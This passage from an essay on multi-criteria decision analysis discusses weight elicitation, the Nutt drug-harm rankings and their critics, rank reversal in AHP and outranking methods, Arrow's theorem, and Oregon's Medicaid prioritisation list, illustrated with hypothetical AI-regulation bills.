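Sun and colleagues had each person answer two sets of questions, one built around the most important criterion and one around the least important. The choice of set significantly affected the weights, as they had predicted. A method that uses both sets together reduced the bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) also found anchoring in swing weights when students chose between means of transport.

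### Ranking twenty drugs in a day

The best-known public argument about weights concerns drugs. In 2007 David Nutt, a British psychopharmacologist, and his colleagues ranked drugs by averaging experts' ratings on nine kinds of harm. Critics objected to the choice of criteria and the lack of weights. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) ranked drugs again, using a full multi-criteria analysis.

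The government's advisory council on drugs had already drawn up 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to the user, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, injury and economic cost. In June 2010, members of an independent committee of drug experts and two outside specialists met for a one-day workshop. Before any weighting, they scored 20 drugs on every criterion from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the most harmful of the drugs), for a total of 320 scores.

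To set the weights, the facilitator asked the participants to compare the swings from 0 to 100 on different criteria. They had to judge how big each difference in harm was and answer "how much do you care about that difference". They first compared criteria within a group. For example, they gave the swing on deaths from a drug's direct toxicity 80 per cent of the weight of the swing on indirect deaths, such as those from road accidents or lung cancer. Then they compared the groups with each other. Economic cost received the largest weight, 12.8 per cent, followed by injury to others with 11.5 and crime with 10.2. Harm to users made up 46 per cent of the total weight and harm to others 54 per cent.

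| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Methamphetamine was a distant fourth with 33, while tobacco scored 26 and cannabis 20. The totals had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' classes under British law.

Nutt and colleagues could check some of the scores. For five drugs, the panel's scores for direct lethality correlated at 0.98 or more with death statistics, and its scores for dependence correlated at 0.95 with an American survey. They had no such check for the weights, which they said "cannot be cross-validated with objective data". Instead, they tested how much the weights would have to change for another drug to rank first. Crack would do so only if harm to users rose from 46 per cent of the total weight to nearly 70. Heroin would need more than 15 extra percentage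 points on one of the two criteria for deaths.

So alcohol's first place doesn't depend on the exact weights. But this kind of test takes the panel's scores and list of criteria as given, and the strongest criticisms were about those.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, objected that the panel had measured harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly for the whole country. Tobacco scored 26 and GHB, a sedative used as a party drug, scored 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. The panel had judged the two drugs equally harmful to each user, so the difference in the number of users barely affected the scores. Caulkins and colleagues called hiding the number of users in this way "analytical malpractice".

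They also argued that weights are values, and that voters can't leave those to scientists without asking whether the scientists share them. They thought adding up the harms would fail even with shared values, because the harms interact. A drug that was addictive but harmless would be like water, and a deadly one that nobody wanted to take would be like arsenic. The dangerous drugs are both addictive and deadly. They recommended showing policymakers the whole matrix without totals, with separate rows for each drug under different laws. This is close to the third view.

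Nutt replied in "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". According to Medical Xpress (2011), he admitted that the ranking "ain't perfect" but thought it good enough to be useful, since any law that classifies drugs already puts each one at a single point on a scale. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect ranking, but it doesn't explain why harm per user and harm to a whole country should be added together.

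### Do the repeats support the weights?

Panels in Europe, Australia and New Zealand have since repeated the exercise, and all of them ranked alcohol first or close to it. In July 2024, 17 American experts spent two days scoring 19 drugs on 18 criteria, which were the British list plus withdrawal and legal consequences. *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman et al., 2025) reports that fentanyl came first with 90, followed by methamphetamine (84), crack (83), heroin (82) and alcohol (73). For the drugs the studies had in common, the American totals correlated with the British ones at 0.87 and with those from the other three panels at 0.72 to 0.89.

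Broman and colleagues take these correlations as evidence that the findings are valid, but the panels weren't fully independent. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* notes that one senior author took part in all five of the earlier studies it compared, which probably made them more consistent. Lawrence Phillips, who co-wrote the 2010 study, also ran the American meeting.

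Some of the American participants wanted to score the harm to each user separately from the number of users. Phillips told them that earlier panels had considered both together. Yet the 2010 article says its criteria for users show the extent of individual harm, and Caulkins and colleagues read it the same way. Two panels may therefore have scored different things under the same heading.

We can learn very little about weights from agreement on totals. In the American study, fentanyl stayed first when the weight on direct deaths, the most heavily weighted criterion, was cut to zero, and also when harm to others was given all the weight. A drug that scores badly on almost every criterion will rank near the top with almost any weights. Broman and colleagues write that "data cannot provide weights" and suggest asking politicians, police and drug users for theirs.

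Other groups may well answer differently. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* reports that most expert studies rank alcohol as the most harmful drug and cannabis in the middle. In two earlier studies, drug users ranked cannabis as the least harmful, and in one of them they put alcohol slightly below the traditional illegal drugs. But these were overall ratings, so the users may have disagreed with the experts about the facts as well as the values.

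### What the defence can rely on

Decision analysts ran many of the experiments that found these errors, but they don't conclude that weights are worthless. They argue first that bad questions cause the worst errors. Replacing importance ratings with swing weights raised Fischer's index from 0.12 to 0.62, which is hard to explain if the answers measure nothing.

They can also check one answer against another, as with the legislator's choice between L and D. But a person can answer consistently even if she got her number from the wording of the first question, so asking again from the opposite end, as Sun and colleagues did, is a better test.

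Sensitivity analysis helps most when the result holds under large changes in the weights, as it did for alcohol, because then nobody needs to know the weights exactly. For the three bills, it shows that C's lead is too narrow to survive even the small anchoring error described above.

Another defence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who showed in the 1970s that exact weights often matter little. He studied predictions such as how well graduate students would do, based on test scores and grades. Standardising the predictors and adding them with equal weights often worked about as well as using weights fitted to the data, and better than experts' judgement. If equal weights do that well, interviewing a legislator for hours to set the weights may not be worthwhile.

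But Dawes could compare his formulas against how the students later did. No later event would show what a month of delay was worth in a choice between L, C and D. His predictors also tended to rise together, since students with good grades usually have good test scores, and when predictors do this, most sensible weights produce a similar order. This is partly true of drug harms too. The criteria for the three bills conflict, and equal weights give D a clear win only because two of the three criteria favour it.

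The sceptics' case is strongest where people have no settled view to report. Sun and colleagues cite research finding that people often construct their preferences while answering the questions. A decision analyst can accept this and still defend the interview, because a legislator who has never thought about what a month is worth has to decide somehow, and careful questions may help her do it well. But the weight then records a decision she has just made and is free to change tomorrow, so the analyst shouldn't present it as a measurement of what she wanted all along.

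An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could ask congressional staff to weight the criteria for real AI bills, and randomly vary the ranges, the level of detail in the list and the starting point. They could repeat the questions a month later and see whether the weights predict how the same people choose between new pairs of bills. People whose answers had changed could look at both versions and say which they stood by.

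It would be useful to compare how much the weights depend on the wording of the questions with how much they differ between people. Suppose one group of staff values a month at 4 points of risk reduction and another values it at 10. If changing the questions moves each group's answer by about a point, the weights reflect a real disagreement. If it moves each answer by six points, the wording matters as much as which group is answering, and the weights would be of little use to a legislator.

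## Does rank reversal discredit the methods?

When the analyst first added up the scores, the certification scheme (C) led with 0.52, and the licensing agency (L) and the disclosure law (D) tied at 0.50. Now the sponsors of voluntary access (V) ask her to include their proposal. She stretches each scale to cover the new range of scores, keeps the legislator's weights and adds up again:

| Option | Risk reduction (weight 0.5) | Release delay (weight 0.3) | Openness (weight 0.2) | Total |
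|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.533 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.586 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.593 |
| V | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.300 |

D now comes first because of an option that came last, although nobody has changed their mind about C or D. This is *rank reversal*, a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third. Some critics think a method that allows it can't be trusted.

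### A month becomes more expensive

The weights stayed the same, but adding V widened the ranges they cover. Before, a month of delay counted as much as 6 points of risk reduction. Now the 0.5 weight on risk reduction covers 70 points and the 0.3 weight on delay covers six months, so a month counts as much as 7 points. The value of a point of openness has also risen, from 4 points of risk reduction to about 4.7.

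C leads D by 20 points on risk reduction. At the old rates, C's longer delay and lower openness together subtracted 18 points, so C won. At the new rates, which the legislator never agreed to, they subtract 21, so D wins.

The analyst can restore the old rates by adjusting the weights to the new ranges. Seventy points at 0.01 each make 0.70, six months at 0.06 make 0.36, and six points of openness at 0.04 make 0.24. Dividing each by their sum, 1.3, makes the weights add up to 1 again. C then leads with 0.585, L and D tie at 0.569, and V gets 0.277. Asking the legislator for new swing weights should have the same effect if she answers consistently.

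### Bills that nobody would vote for

In the second half of 2026, new plans for governing frontier AI appeared almost every month. An analyst who extended the scoring scales to fit each new plan but left the weights unchanged could have changed her advice repeatedly without learning anything new about the earlier plans.

An advocate could also cause a rank reversal on purpose. Suppose a supporter of L adds a worse licensing bill to the original three, with 60 points of risk reduction, a twelve-month delay and an openness score of 3. L dominates this bill, but adding it widens the range of delays from five months to eleven, so a month is worth only about 2.7 points. L moves into first place with 0.66, ahead of C with 0.55 and D with 0.50. Even if the added bill's delay were only six and a half months, L would still rank ahead of C.

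A supporter of D could instead add a bill that does nothing about risk, delays releases by a month and scores 3 on openness. D dominates that bill and now wins with 0.69, against 0.63 for C and 0.50 for L.

Removing dominated options before setting the scales stops both tricks but not cleverer ones. If the slow licensing bill reduced risk by 81 points, L would no longer dominate it, so the bill would stay in the comparison and L would still come first.

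The formula that Barnett and colleagues used to search for policy packages seems to have the same weakness. It divides each part of the score by its standard deviation across random packages, so how much one criterion counts against another depends on which actions are on the list. Suppose one package reduces harm by 0.2 points more than another but costs 4 points more, and public support is equal. If the standard deviations are 0.25 for harm and 4 for cost, the extra harm reduction counts for 0.8 and the extra cost for 1, so the cheaper package wins with equal weights. If adding a few expensive actions to the list then raises the standard deviation of cost to 6, the extra cost counts for only 0.67, and the more expensive package wins. This example is inferred from the formula and uses invented numbers; the researchers did not observe such a reversal.

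### How the analytic hierarchy process works

Most of the argument about rank reversal concerns the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which Thomas Saaty of the University of Pittsburgh developed. It is one of the most widely used multi-criteria methods. In its original form it has four steps:

1. For each criterion, a person compares the options two at a time and says how many times better one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9.
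2. The analyst turns these ratios into *priorities* that add up to one. If one hat is three times as stylish as another, their priorities for style are 0.75 and 0.25.
3. The person compares the criteria in the same way, which gives weights that also add up to one.
4. The analyst multiplies each priority by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results.

The method is popular partly because people find these comparisons easy to make. Rank reversal arises because the priorities must add up to one, so every new option takes a share from the others.

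Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed what this can do. Call their three options P, Q and R, and give the three criteria equal weights. The last two columns show each option's overall priority before and after somebody adds an exact copy of Q:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
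| P | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Q | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Q led P at first, but P leads comfortably once the copy is added. The cause is again a change in exchange rates. The scores on each of the first two criteria originally added up to 11, so Q's eight-point lead on one cancelled P's eight-point lead on the other. The copy raises the first sum to 20 and the second to 12, so a point on the first criterion is now worth 60 per cent as much as a point on the second.

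A new option can change the ranking even if it isn't a copy of an existing one. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, gives an example in which two options tie until a third is added. One of the original two dominates the third, and the other then ranks first.

### Dyer, Saaty and the two hats

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called the method's rankings arbitrary and blamed its assumption that a person can weight the criteria without knowing the options. Schoner illustrates the problem with houses. Location is worth four times as much as size in one house, but size is worth two and a half times as much as location in another, so nobody can say which criterion matters more without knowing which houses are being compared.

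Saaty replied in the same issue of Management Science with *An Exposition of the AHP in Reply to the Paper* (1990), and kept defending the method for years. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he argued that the order of two options sometimes ought to change when a third is added.

One of his examples is a woman choosing between two hats. She gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. The first hat is three times as stylish and the two are equally rare, so she prefers the first, with priorities of 0.6 and 0.4. Then the shop assistant finds another hat identical to the first. She doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat, so she now considers the second hat six times as rare as either of the others. The second hat now gets about half of the total priority, and the two identical hats get about a quarter each.

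Her change of mind is reasonable, but it doesn't justify what happened to P and Q, because nobody in Belton and Gear's example changed a judgement. She changed her judgement about rareness, and any weighted sum would reflect that if the analyst entered the new scores.

Another of Saaty's examples is closer to theirs. Product A is five times as good as product B on quality, B is three times as good as A on price, and the two criteria have equal weights. A leads by 0.54 to 0.46. When a third product is added with the same quality as A but an even worse price, B overtakes A by 0.38 to 0.34, although the ratios between A and B haven't changed. Saaty attributes the reversal to the third product making A look overpriced.

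Shoppers may well react like this. But Saaty also cites a marketing trick in which adding a $1,000 product makes a similar $300 one look like good value next to a $150 one. As before, the added product matches the quality of the more expensive original and has a higher price, but here it makes that original more attractive. The AHP can't produce this result if a product's appeal on price is inversely proportional to its price, because adding a second high-quality product always makes the first one's quality count for less. So even as a description of shoppers, the method gets one of Saaty's two cases backwards.

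Schoner's more basic objection is that psychologists who study such effects want to warn people about them. A legislator swayed by a decoy bill would presumably want her analyst to tell her, and a method whose ranking changes because of the same decoy would not help the analyst do that.

Saaty also describes a company that prefers Jack to Susan because it badly needs his computer skills. After it hires John, who has some of the same skills, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. This reversal seems right because John now works there. If he had only applied for a job, the company would need Jack as much as ever. Similarly, once Congress has passed a disclosure law, the openness a licensing bill provides is worth less, so an analyst should lower the bill's score. The analyst has no reason to lower it while a disclosure bill is only under discussion.

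### When should a third option matter?

A new option can also provide information. Schoner borrows an example from Luce and Raiffa about a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who would like salmon but orders steak, because he thinks a bad cook would do less damage to steak. When the waiter mentions that frogs' legs are available, the man concludes that the chef must be good and switches to salmon. He would still want the salmon if the waiter then said the frogs' legs had run out.

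According to Schoner, one sign that a reversal is justified is that the order doesn't change back when the new option disappears. The hat example shows that this test is too strict, because the woman could reasonably go back to her first choice if the shop sold the duplicate to someone in another country. It is better to ask whether anyone changed a judgement about the original options, and why. A reversal caused by adding V might be justified by that standard. If the companies' offer of voluntary access convinced the legislator that testing needn't delay releases much, she would have a good reason to change L's score.

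A defender of the original AHP can say that copies make an option less special. Schoner answers with a choice of summer activities, judged on enjoyment and benefit to the heart. Someone prefers tennis to golf, then discovers hiking and rates it the same as tennis on both criteria. The AHP may now rank golf first, even though she likes it less than the other two. If scarcity matters to her, she can add it as a criterion.

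*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, published later in *Management Science*, argues more moderately that rank reversal doesn't by itself invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations it suits. Choosing between rival bills doesn't look like one of them, since a second version of D shouldn't make the first version worse.

### Repairing the AHP

The usual repair, the *ideal mode*, divides the scores on each criterion by the best score instead of by their sum. Q then leads P by 0.70 to 0.67, and adding a copy of Q or a dominated option makes no difference because neither changes the best scores. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, recommend this mode for preserving rank, but they still think rank "can and should reverse" in some circumstances.

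The ideal mode can still reverse a ranking when a new option sets a new best score. For example, a new option S might score 18 on the first criterion and 1 on the others. If the analyst now divides by 18 on the first criterion, Q's score there is halved, and P leads with 0.65, followed by Q with 0.54 and S with 0.41. If she keeps dividing by 9, Q stays ahead of P, but S beats both with 0.74. She therefore has to decide whether to keep the old benchmark, and her decision also determines whether S ranks first or last.

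*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) explains why changing the weights also works. When the priorities on a criterion add up to one, that criterion's weight must represent the options' combined total on it. A new option increases that total, so the weight must grow too. In Belton and Gear's example, the analyst would multiply the three weights by 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18, then divide them by their new sum. Q would lead P again, by 0.32 to 0.31.

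The same article discusses a related fault that Finan and Hurley found in 2002. Dropping a sub-criterion on which two options tied should not have affected their order, but it reversed the order because the sub-criterion's weight went to the others under the same heading. An analyst who drops a safety question because L and D have the same answer could therefore change which of them wins. Wedley and Wijnmalen prove that this can't happen when all the criteria are in a single list and keep their relative weights.

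Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also avoids reversals, because dividing a column by its sum then changes every option's result by the same factor. But multiplying treats a cut in delay from six months to three as equal in value to a cut from two months to one, because both halve the delay. It also can't handle a score of zero, such as V's delay.

### Reversals in outranking

Outranking methods can also produce rank reversals. In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) tested ELECTRE II and III, which rank the options, whereas ELECTRE I only produces a shortlist. In six of ten real cases from the published literature, replacing an option that hadn't come first with a worse one changed which option or options came first.

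One analysis had ranked five sites for a wastewater plant in Ireland. When Wang and Triantaphyllou took a point off the third-ranked site on every criterion, the top two sites tied. These two methods rank each option partly by how it compares with all the rest, so making one site worse can help some of its rivals more than others.

A second test split each case into pairs of options and checked whether the results were consistent. If the first option beats the second and the second beats the third, the first should also beat the third. Nine of the ten cases failed. This is a less serious problem for ELECTRE, because outranking methods are not designed to guarantee that kind of consistency.

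In a note on this study in the same journal, Figueira and Roy (2009) accepted that the tests had identified some limitations but disagreed about how to interpret the results. Wang and Triantaphyllou themselves say that reversals tend to occur when options are very close. The Irish case also involved a fairly mild change, from first place to a tie for first. But a legislator who has been told there is one best site, or one best bill, could still be misled.

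Even the shortlist from ELECTRE I can change when an option is added. In the earlier case, risk reduction had a weight of 0.6 and a five-month gap in delay counted as a veto. With only C and D to compare, C outranks D and is the only option on the shortlist. If L is added, it outranks C but can't outrank D because of the veto. The shortlist then becomes L and D, although C still outranks D.

PROMETHEE has a similar problem because its full ranking also depends on comparing every option with every other. Wang and Triantaphyllou cite a 1996 article by De Keyser and Peeters, who pointed out that adding or deleting an option can reverse the ranking.

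Counting how often each option wins under random weights can also produce rank reversals. If four senators each introduced a slightly different version of D, the versions could split D's 71 per cent share into about 18 per cent each, and L, with 23 per cent, would become the most frequent winner. Similar candidates split the vote in elections the same way.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

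The comparison with elections goes further. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how researchers have applied the theorem to criteria, with each criterion ranking the options as a voter would. The conditions are then:

- The method works whatever order each criterion puts the options in.
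- It always produces a complete ranking, perhaps with ties but without circles.
- If every criterion favours one option over another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always gets its way.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

With three or more options and at least two criteria, no method that uses only rankings meets all five conditions. (The last one is about changing a third option's position, not adding a new option, but both ideas rule out letting a third option affect the order of the other two.)

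Majority voting shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose amendments lengthen C's delay to seven months and raise its openness score to 9. L now beats C on risk reduction and delay, C beats D on risk reduction and openness, and D beats L on delay and openness. If each criterion has one vote, each bill beats one rival and loses to the other, so majority voting can't rank them.

The methods avoid this impossibility in different ways. The weighted sum uses more than rankings, because it compares the size of a gain on one criterion with the size of a loss on another. Interval scales alone don't allow that comparison. Amartya Sen showed that even exact measures of each voter's preferences don't remove the impossibility unless they are comparable between voters. Similarly, somebody has to supply exchange rates between the criteria.

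Grades are another way to make criteria comparable. If the legislator grades each bill on each criterion from "terrible" to "excellent", the analyst can rank the bills by their middle grade. This method meets all of the conditions, once they are adapted for grades. But "good" on openness then has to be comparable to "good" on risk reduction, and deciding what counts as "good" on each criterion is a value judgement much like setting an exchange rate.

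Someone who doesn't want to make such comparisons can give up the complete ranking. Ranking one option above another only when it dominates the other meets the remaining conditions, but it leaves L, C, D and V entirely unranked. Putting catastrophe prevention first gives a complete ranking, but that criterion then decides every comparison between options that differ on it, which makes it what Arrow called a dictator. ELECTRE II and III and PROMETHEE let other options affect how two options are ranked against each other.

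The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem doesn't apply to moral criteria because a criterion's ranking of the options is fixed, unlike a voter's. This is a good objection if the legislator knows exactly how the three bills compare on every criterion. But an analyst usually has to choose a method before she has the scores, and she may want to test it with different estimates. She needs a method that works for a wide range of rankings, even if only one of them is correct.

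### Which methods the objection hits

| Method | Can a third option reverse the order of two others? |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed scales and weights | No |
| Weighted sum with scales stretched to fit the options | Yes, unless the weights change to match |
| AHP with priorities that add up to one | Yes, even if the third option is a copy |
| AHP in ideal mode | Only if it sets a new best score and the benchmark moves |
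| ELECTRE I | It can change the shortlist but not which of the two outranks the other |
| ELECTRE II and III, and PROMETHEE's full ranking | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes, if it is the best option in some future |
| Strict priority or a fixed minimum standard | No |

The objection is strongest against the original AHP and against weighted sums that stretch the scales without adjusting the weights. Both methods change the exchange rates between criteria without anyone having chosen the change, and an analyst can easily avoid this. Reversals in ELECTRE and PROMETHEE are harder to remove because they come from comparing each option with all the others. They are a good reason not to rely on a full ranking from those methods when the options are close.

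But a method can be free of rank reversals and still give bad recommendations. Strict priority never reverses two options, yet it would rank a bill higher for a tiny gain in safety even if that bill took years longer. A weighted sum with fixed scales would also keep the bills in the same order when another bill was added or removed, even if the legislator's weights were badly wrong.

The simplest way to protect the ranking of the AI bills from reversal is to write down the exchange rates in ordinary units before any new proposal arrives. If the original rates are kept and totals are still measured from the same imaginary proposal, V gets 12 points, and L, C and D stay at 50, 52 and 50.

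## Which value judgements are made outside the weights?

Fixed exchange rates protect a ranking from new proposals, but setting them is only one of the decisions a comparison requires. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* lists eight steps that most multi-criteria methods share: define the problem, choose the criteria, measure how the options perform, score them, weight the criteria, calculate the totals, deal with uncertainty and report the findings. Weighting is the fifth step, so a legislator who argues only about the weights has already accepted somebody else's judgements in the first four.

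### The question, the options and the criteria

The choice of question favours some proposals before anyone assigns weights. If congressional staff ask which bill would best prevent an AI catastrophe, delay and openness become side effects and the licensing agency (L) starts ahead. If they ask how the public can hold AI companies to account, the disclosure law (D) starts ahead.

Whoever lists the options can also leave out the one that would have won. The matrix has no row for an international halt, which Barnett and Scher want. It also omits the journalist's idea of a licensing agency that publishes its reasons. With his scores and the original exchange rates, that agency would have beaten every option in the matrix.

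Choosing the criteria takes longer. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment* reviews the field and reports that defining criteria is long, difficult and subjective, and that some, such as equity, are hard to turn into a scale. People may drop a criterion just to save work, which is why the tool for scoring laws uses only five of ten attributes. Leaving out a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but nobody has to defend that choice. For example, Zuckerberg would surely object that the illustrative matrix gives no weight to America's lead over foreign competitors.

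Leaving a criterion out of the weights is sometimes justified. In Kazakhstan, researchers asked an advisory committee to divide 100 points among criteria such as effectiveness, safety and the severity of the disease. *The Use of Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for Health Benefit Package Design* explains that the researchers shared Baltussen and colleagues' doubts about asking a committee to weight cost, so they left cost for the discussion afterwards. This is sensible, but a cheap drug and an expensive one with the same effects then get the same total, which could badly mislead a reader who sees only the totals.

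An analyst can also count the same thing twice. Suppose a patients' group asks her to add a criterion for access to new treatments. Patients lose access because of the delay, so L, the certification scheme (C) and D get the same scores on access as on delay: 0, 0.8 and 1. The legislator had rated the swings on risk reduction, delay and openness at 100, 60 and 40, and she rates the swing on access at 30. D wins with 0.57, ahead of C with 0.56 and L with 0.43.

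If she was already thinking of patients when she gave delay a weight of 60, the same harm now counts for up to 90. The analyst can check by asking whether she would mind the delay if no patient had to wait. If she wouldn't, the analyst should drop one of the two columns. If she has other reasons to dislike delay, she should weight the delay column for those reasons alone.

### Same weights, different facts

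Someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly might accept all the legislator's weights and still oppose L. He thinks dangerous systems are a long way off and the agency would have little to block, so he scores L's risk reduction at 60 instead of 80. On the same 30-to-80 scale, that converts to 0.6 instead of 1, and L's total falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Someone who expects very fast progress might score L's risk reduction at 90, which raises its total to 0.60 and puts it ahead of C. (She has to keep the original scale, although 90 is above its top.) If the other scores stay the same, L comes first whenever its risk-reduction score is above 82.

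At a hearing, these two would probably sound as if they disagreed about how much safety matters. One way to check is to ask whether they would still disagree if they both knew what AI systems could do in five years and how well the agency would work. If they wouldn't, the dispute is factual, and better forecasts might help. Otherwise, more evidence won't settle it.

The distinction is less clear in practice because weights can depend on forecasts. The legislator may require 6 points of risk reduction to accept a month of delay because she expects AI to produce new medicines soon. If progress is slow, patients lose less by waiting, so she should lower that figure. A forecast of slow progress therefore reduces both the benefit of licensing and the harm from waiting for it, and an analyst who adopts that forecast needs to change the weight on delay as well as the risk score.

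How to treat uncertainty is also partly a question of values. L ranked first on the biosecurity expert's optimistic scores, and D ranked first on her pessimistic ones. A legislator who asks for "cautious" estimates may think she is being careful about catastrophe, but if the analyst takes "cautious" to mean pessimistic about whether each scheme will work, she ends up with D, the bill that does least about catastrophic risk.

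### One matrix, three winners

Even if everyone agrees on the scores, the choice depends on the method:

| Method | Choice among L, C and D |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 0.5 for risk reduction, 0.3 for delay, 0.2 for openness | C |
| Weighted sum: equal weights | D |
| Weighted sum: 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | L |
| Outranking (ELECTRE I): 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | None; all three stay on the shortlist |
| Strict priority for risk reduction | L |
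| At least 40 points of risk reduction, then the least delay | C |

The weights only partly explain why the methods give different results. The first weighted sum and ELECTRE I use the same three weights, but the weighted sum selects C and ELECTRE I selects nothing. The last two methods use no weights.

Each method rests on assumptions about whether months saved can make up for lost safety and whether the size of a difference matters. A legislator might reject any of these assumptions if someone explained it to her. An analyst who picks a method because her software offers it makes these judgements for the legislator, probably without either of them noticing.

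Choosing a method would be less contentious if researchers could establish which one is best. In 1989, Triantaphyllou and S. H. Mann tried to do so by comparing the weighted sum, a method that multiplies scores instead of adding them, and two versions of the analytic hierarchy process. They judged each method by two criteria: it should agree with simple addition when everything is in one unit, and its first choice should stay first when a worse option replaces one of the lower-ranked options.

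But choosing a method on two criteria is itself a multi-criteria problem, so they used each method in turn to make the choice. Each one ranked a method other than itself as the best, a result called the *decision-making paradox*.

The result depends on the choice of methods and tests, and the first test obviously favours the weighted sum. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could choose a method without first deciding what a good one should do. This doesn't make the choice arbitrary. If the legislator says that saving four months could make up for losing 30 points of risk reduction, then giving risk strict priority misrepresents her view. But whether it could is a value judgement that she has to make herself.

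### Oregon's list

When Oregon tried to rank nearly all medical treatments, it learned how much a formula can leave out. In 1987 the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, stopped paying for organ transplants. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, died after the state refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant.

John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the Oregon senate, wanted to insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for it by dropping the least effective treatments. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes how a commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would draw a line across the list and pay for everything above it.

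Five of the commission's eleven members were doctors. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan as state officials, explain how the commission got its numbers. Hundreds of specialists estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment. The public supplied the values through twelve hearings, about fifty focus groups and a telephone survey of 1,001 people, who rated symptoms and disabilities from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 ("good health"). The scale itself contained a judgement, since respondents could not rate any condition as worse than death.

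In outline, the commission's formula was:

cost per unit of benefit = cost of treatment ÷ (years the benefit lasts × improvement in quality of life)

Oregon's first list, published in May 1990, ranked about 2,000 procedures, with the lowest cost per unit at the top. Perry and Hotze (2011) write in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that the state might have ended up paying for tooth caps but not for emergency appendicitis surgery. Treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. Bill Gregory, who chaired the commission, called the list "disastrous". He told a meeting of blood specialists that "the computer put diaper rash as a top health concern", according to *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List of Medical Services* in Oncology NEWS International.

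Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A tooth cap costs $50 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for five years, or 0.5 units of benefit at $100 per unit. An operation costs $4,000 and gives a dying patient thirty years in good health, or 30 units at $133 per unit. The cap ranks higher because each unit costs less, even though the operation does sixty times as much good.

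The formula's arithmetic is correct. For $4,000 the state could buy 80 tooth caps, with a total benefit of 40 units, compared with 30 for the operation. Whether 80 slightly better teeth outweigh a life is a moral question, which the commission answered when it chose to divide cost by benefit. Most people disagree with that answer, but a survey about how bad toothache is could not have shown this.

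The data were also poor. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, the health policy expert David Eddy blamed errors in the cost figures and vague descriptions of health states, but also the omission of important values, such as the widespread belief that we must rescue someone whose life is in danger. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the 1990 list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a correlation of −0.08. So the list that caused the outrage wasn't a good ranking by cost-effectiveness, and we can't tell from it how people would have reacted to an accurate one.

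### How the commissioners reordered it

The commission abandoned the formula, sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life last. Within each category, it ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost. The commissioners then moved individual items "by hand" where the ranking still looked wrong to them.

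The new list had 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the state proposed to pay for the first 587. In 1992 the federal government refused permission, saying the list undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. The commission had to discard the telephone survey and instead rank treatments based on the chances of death or disability with and without treatment. Bodenheimer reports that 85 per cent of the items still stayed in almost the same place.

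This could mean that the ranking was sound enough to survive a change of method, or equally that the commissioners knew roughly what order they wanted and moved items until they got it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), found that the 1991 ranking had ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgement, because the evidence on outcomes was far too limited to rank everything scientifically. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the evaluation, says that a treatment's measured benefit had little to do with its final place.

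The office also noticed that the commission had defined some of its options too broadly. A single line on the list could include patients with very good prospects and patients with very poor ones, so a doctor couldn't sensibly use it to decide about an individual. An AI bill has the same problem if its row in the matrix covers both a well-staffed agency and a badly understaffed one.

DiPrete and Coffman concluded that a formula of this kind can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not how important it is to treat it. The Office of Technology Assessment still thought the ranking had been worthwhile, because it might better inform the public and doctors and improve political decisions.

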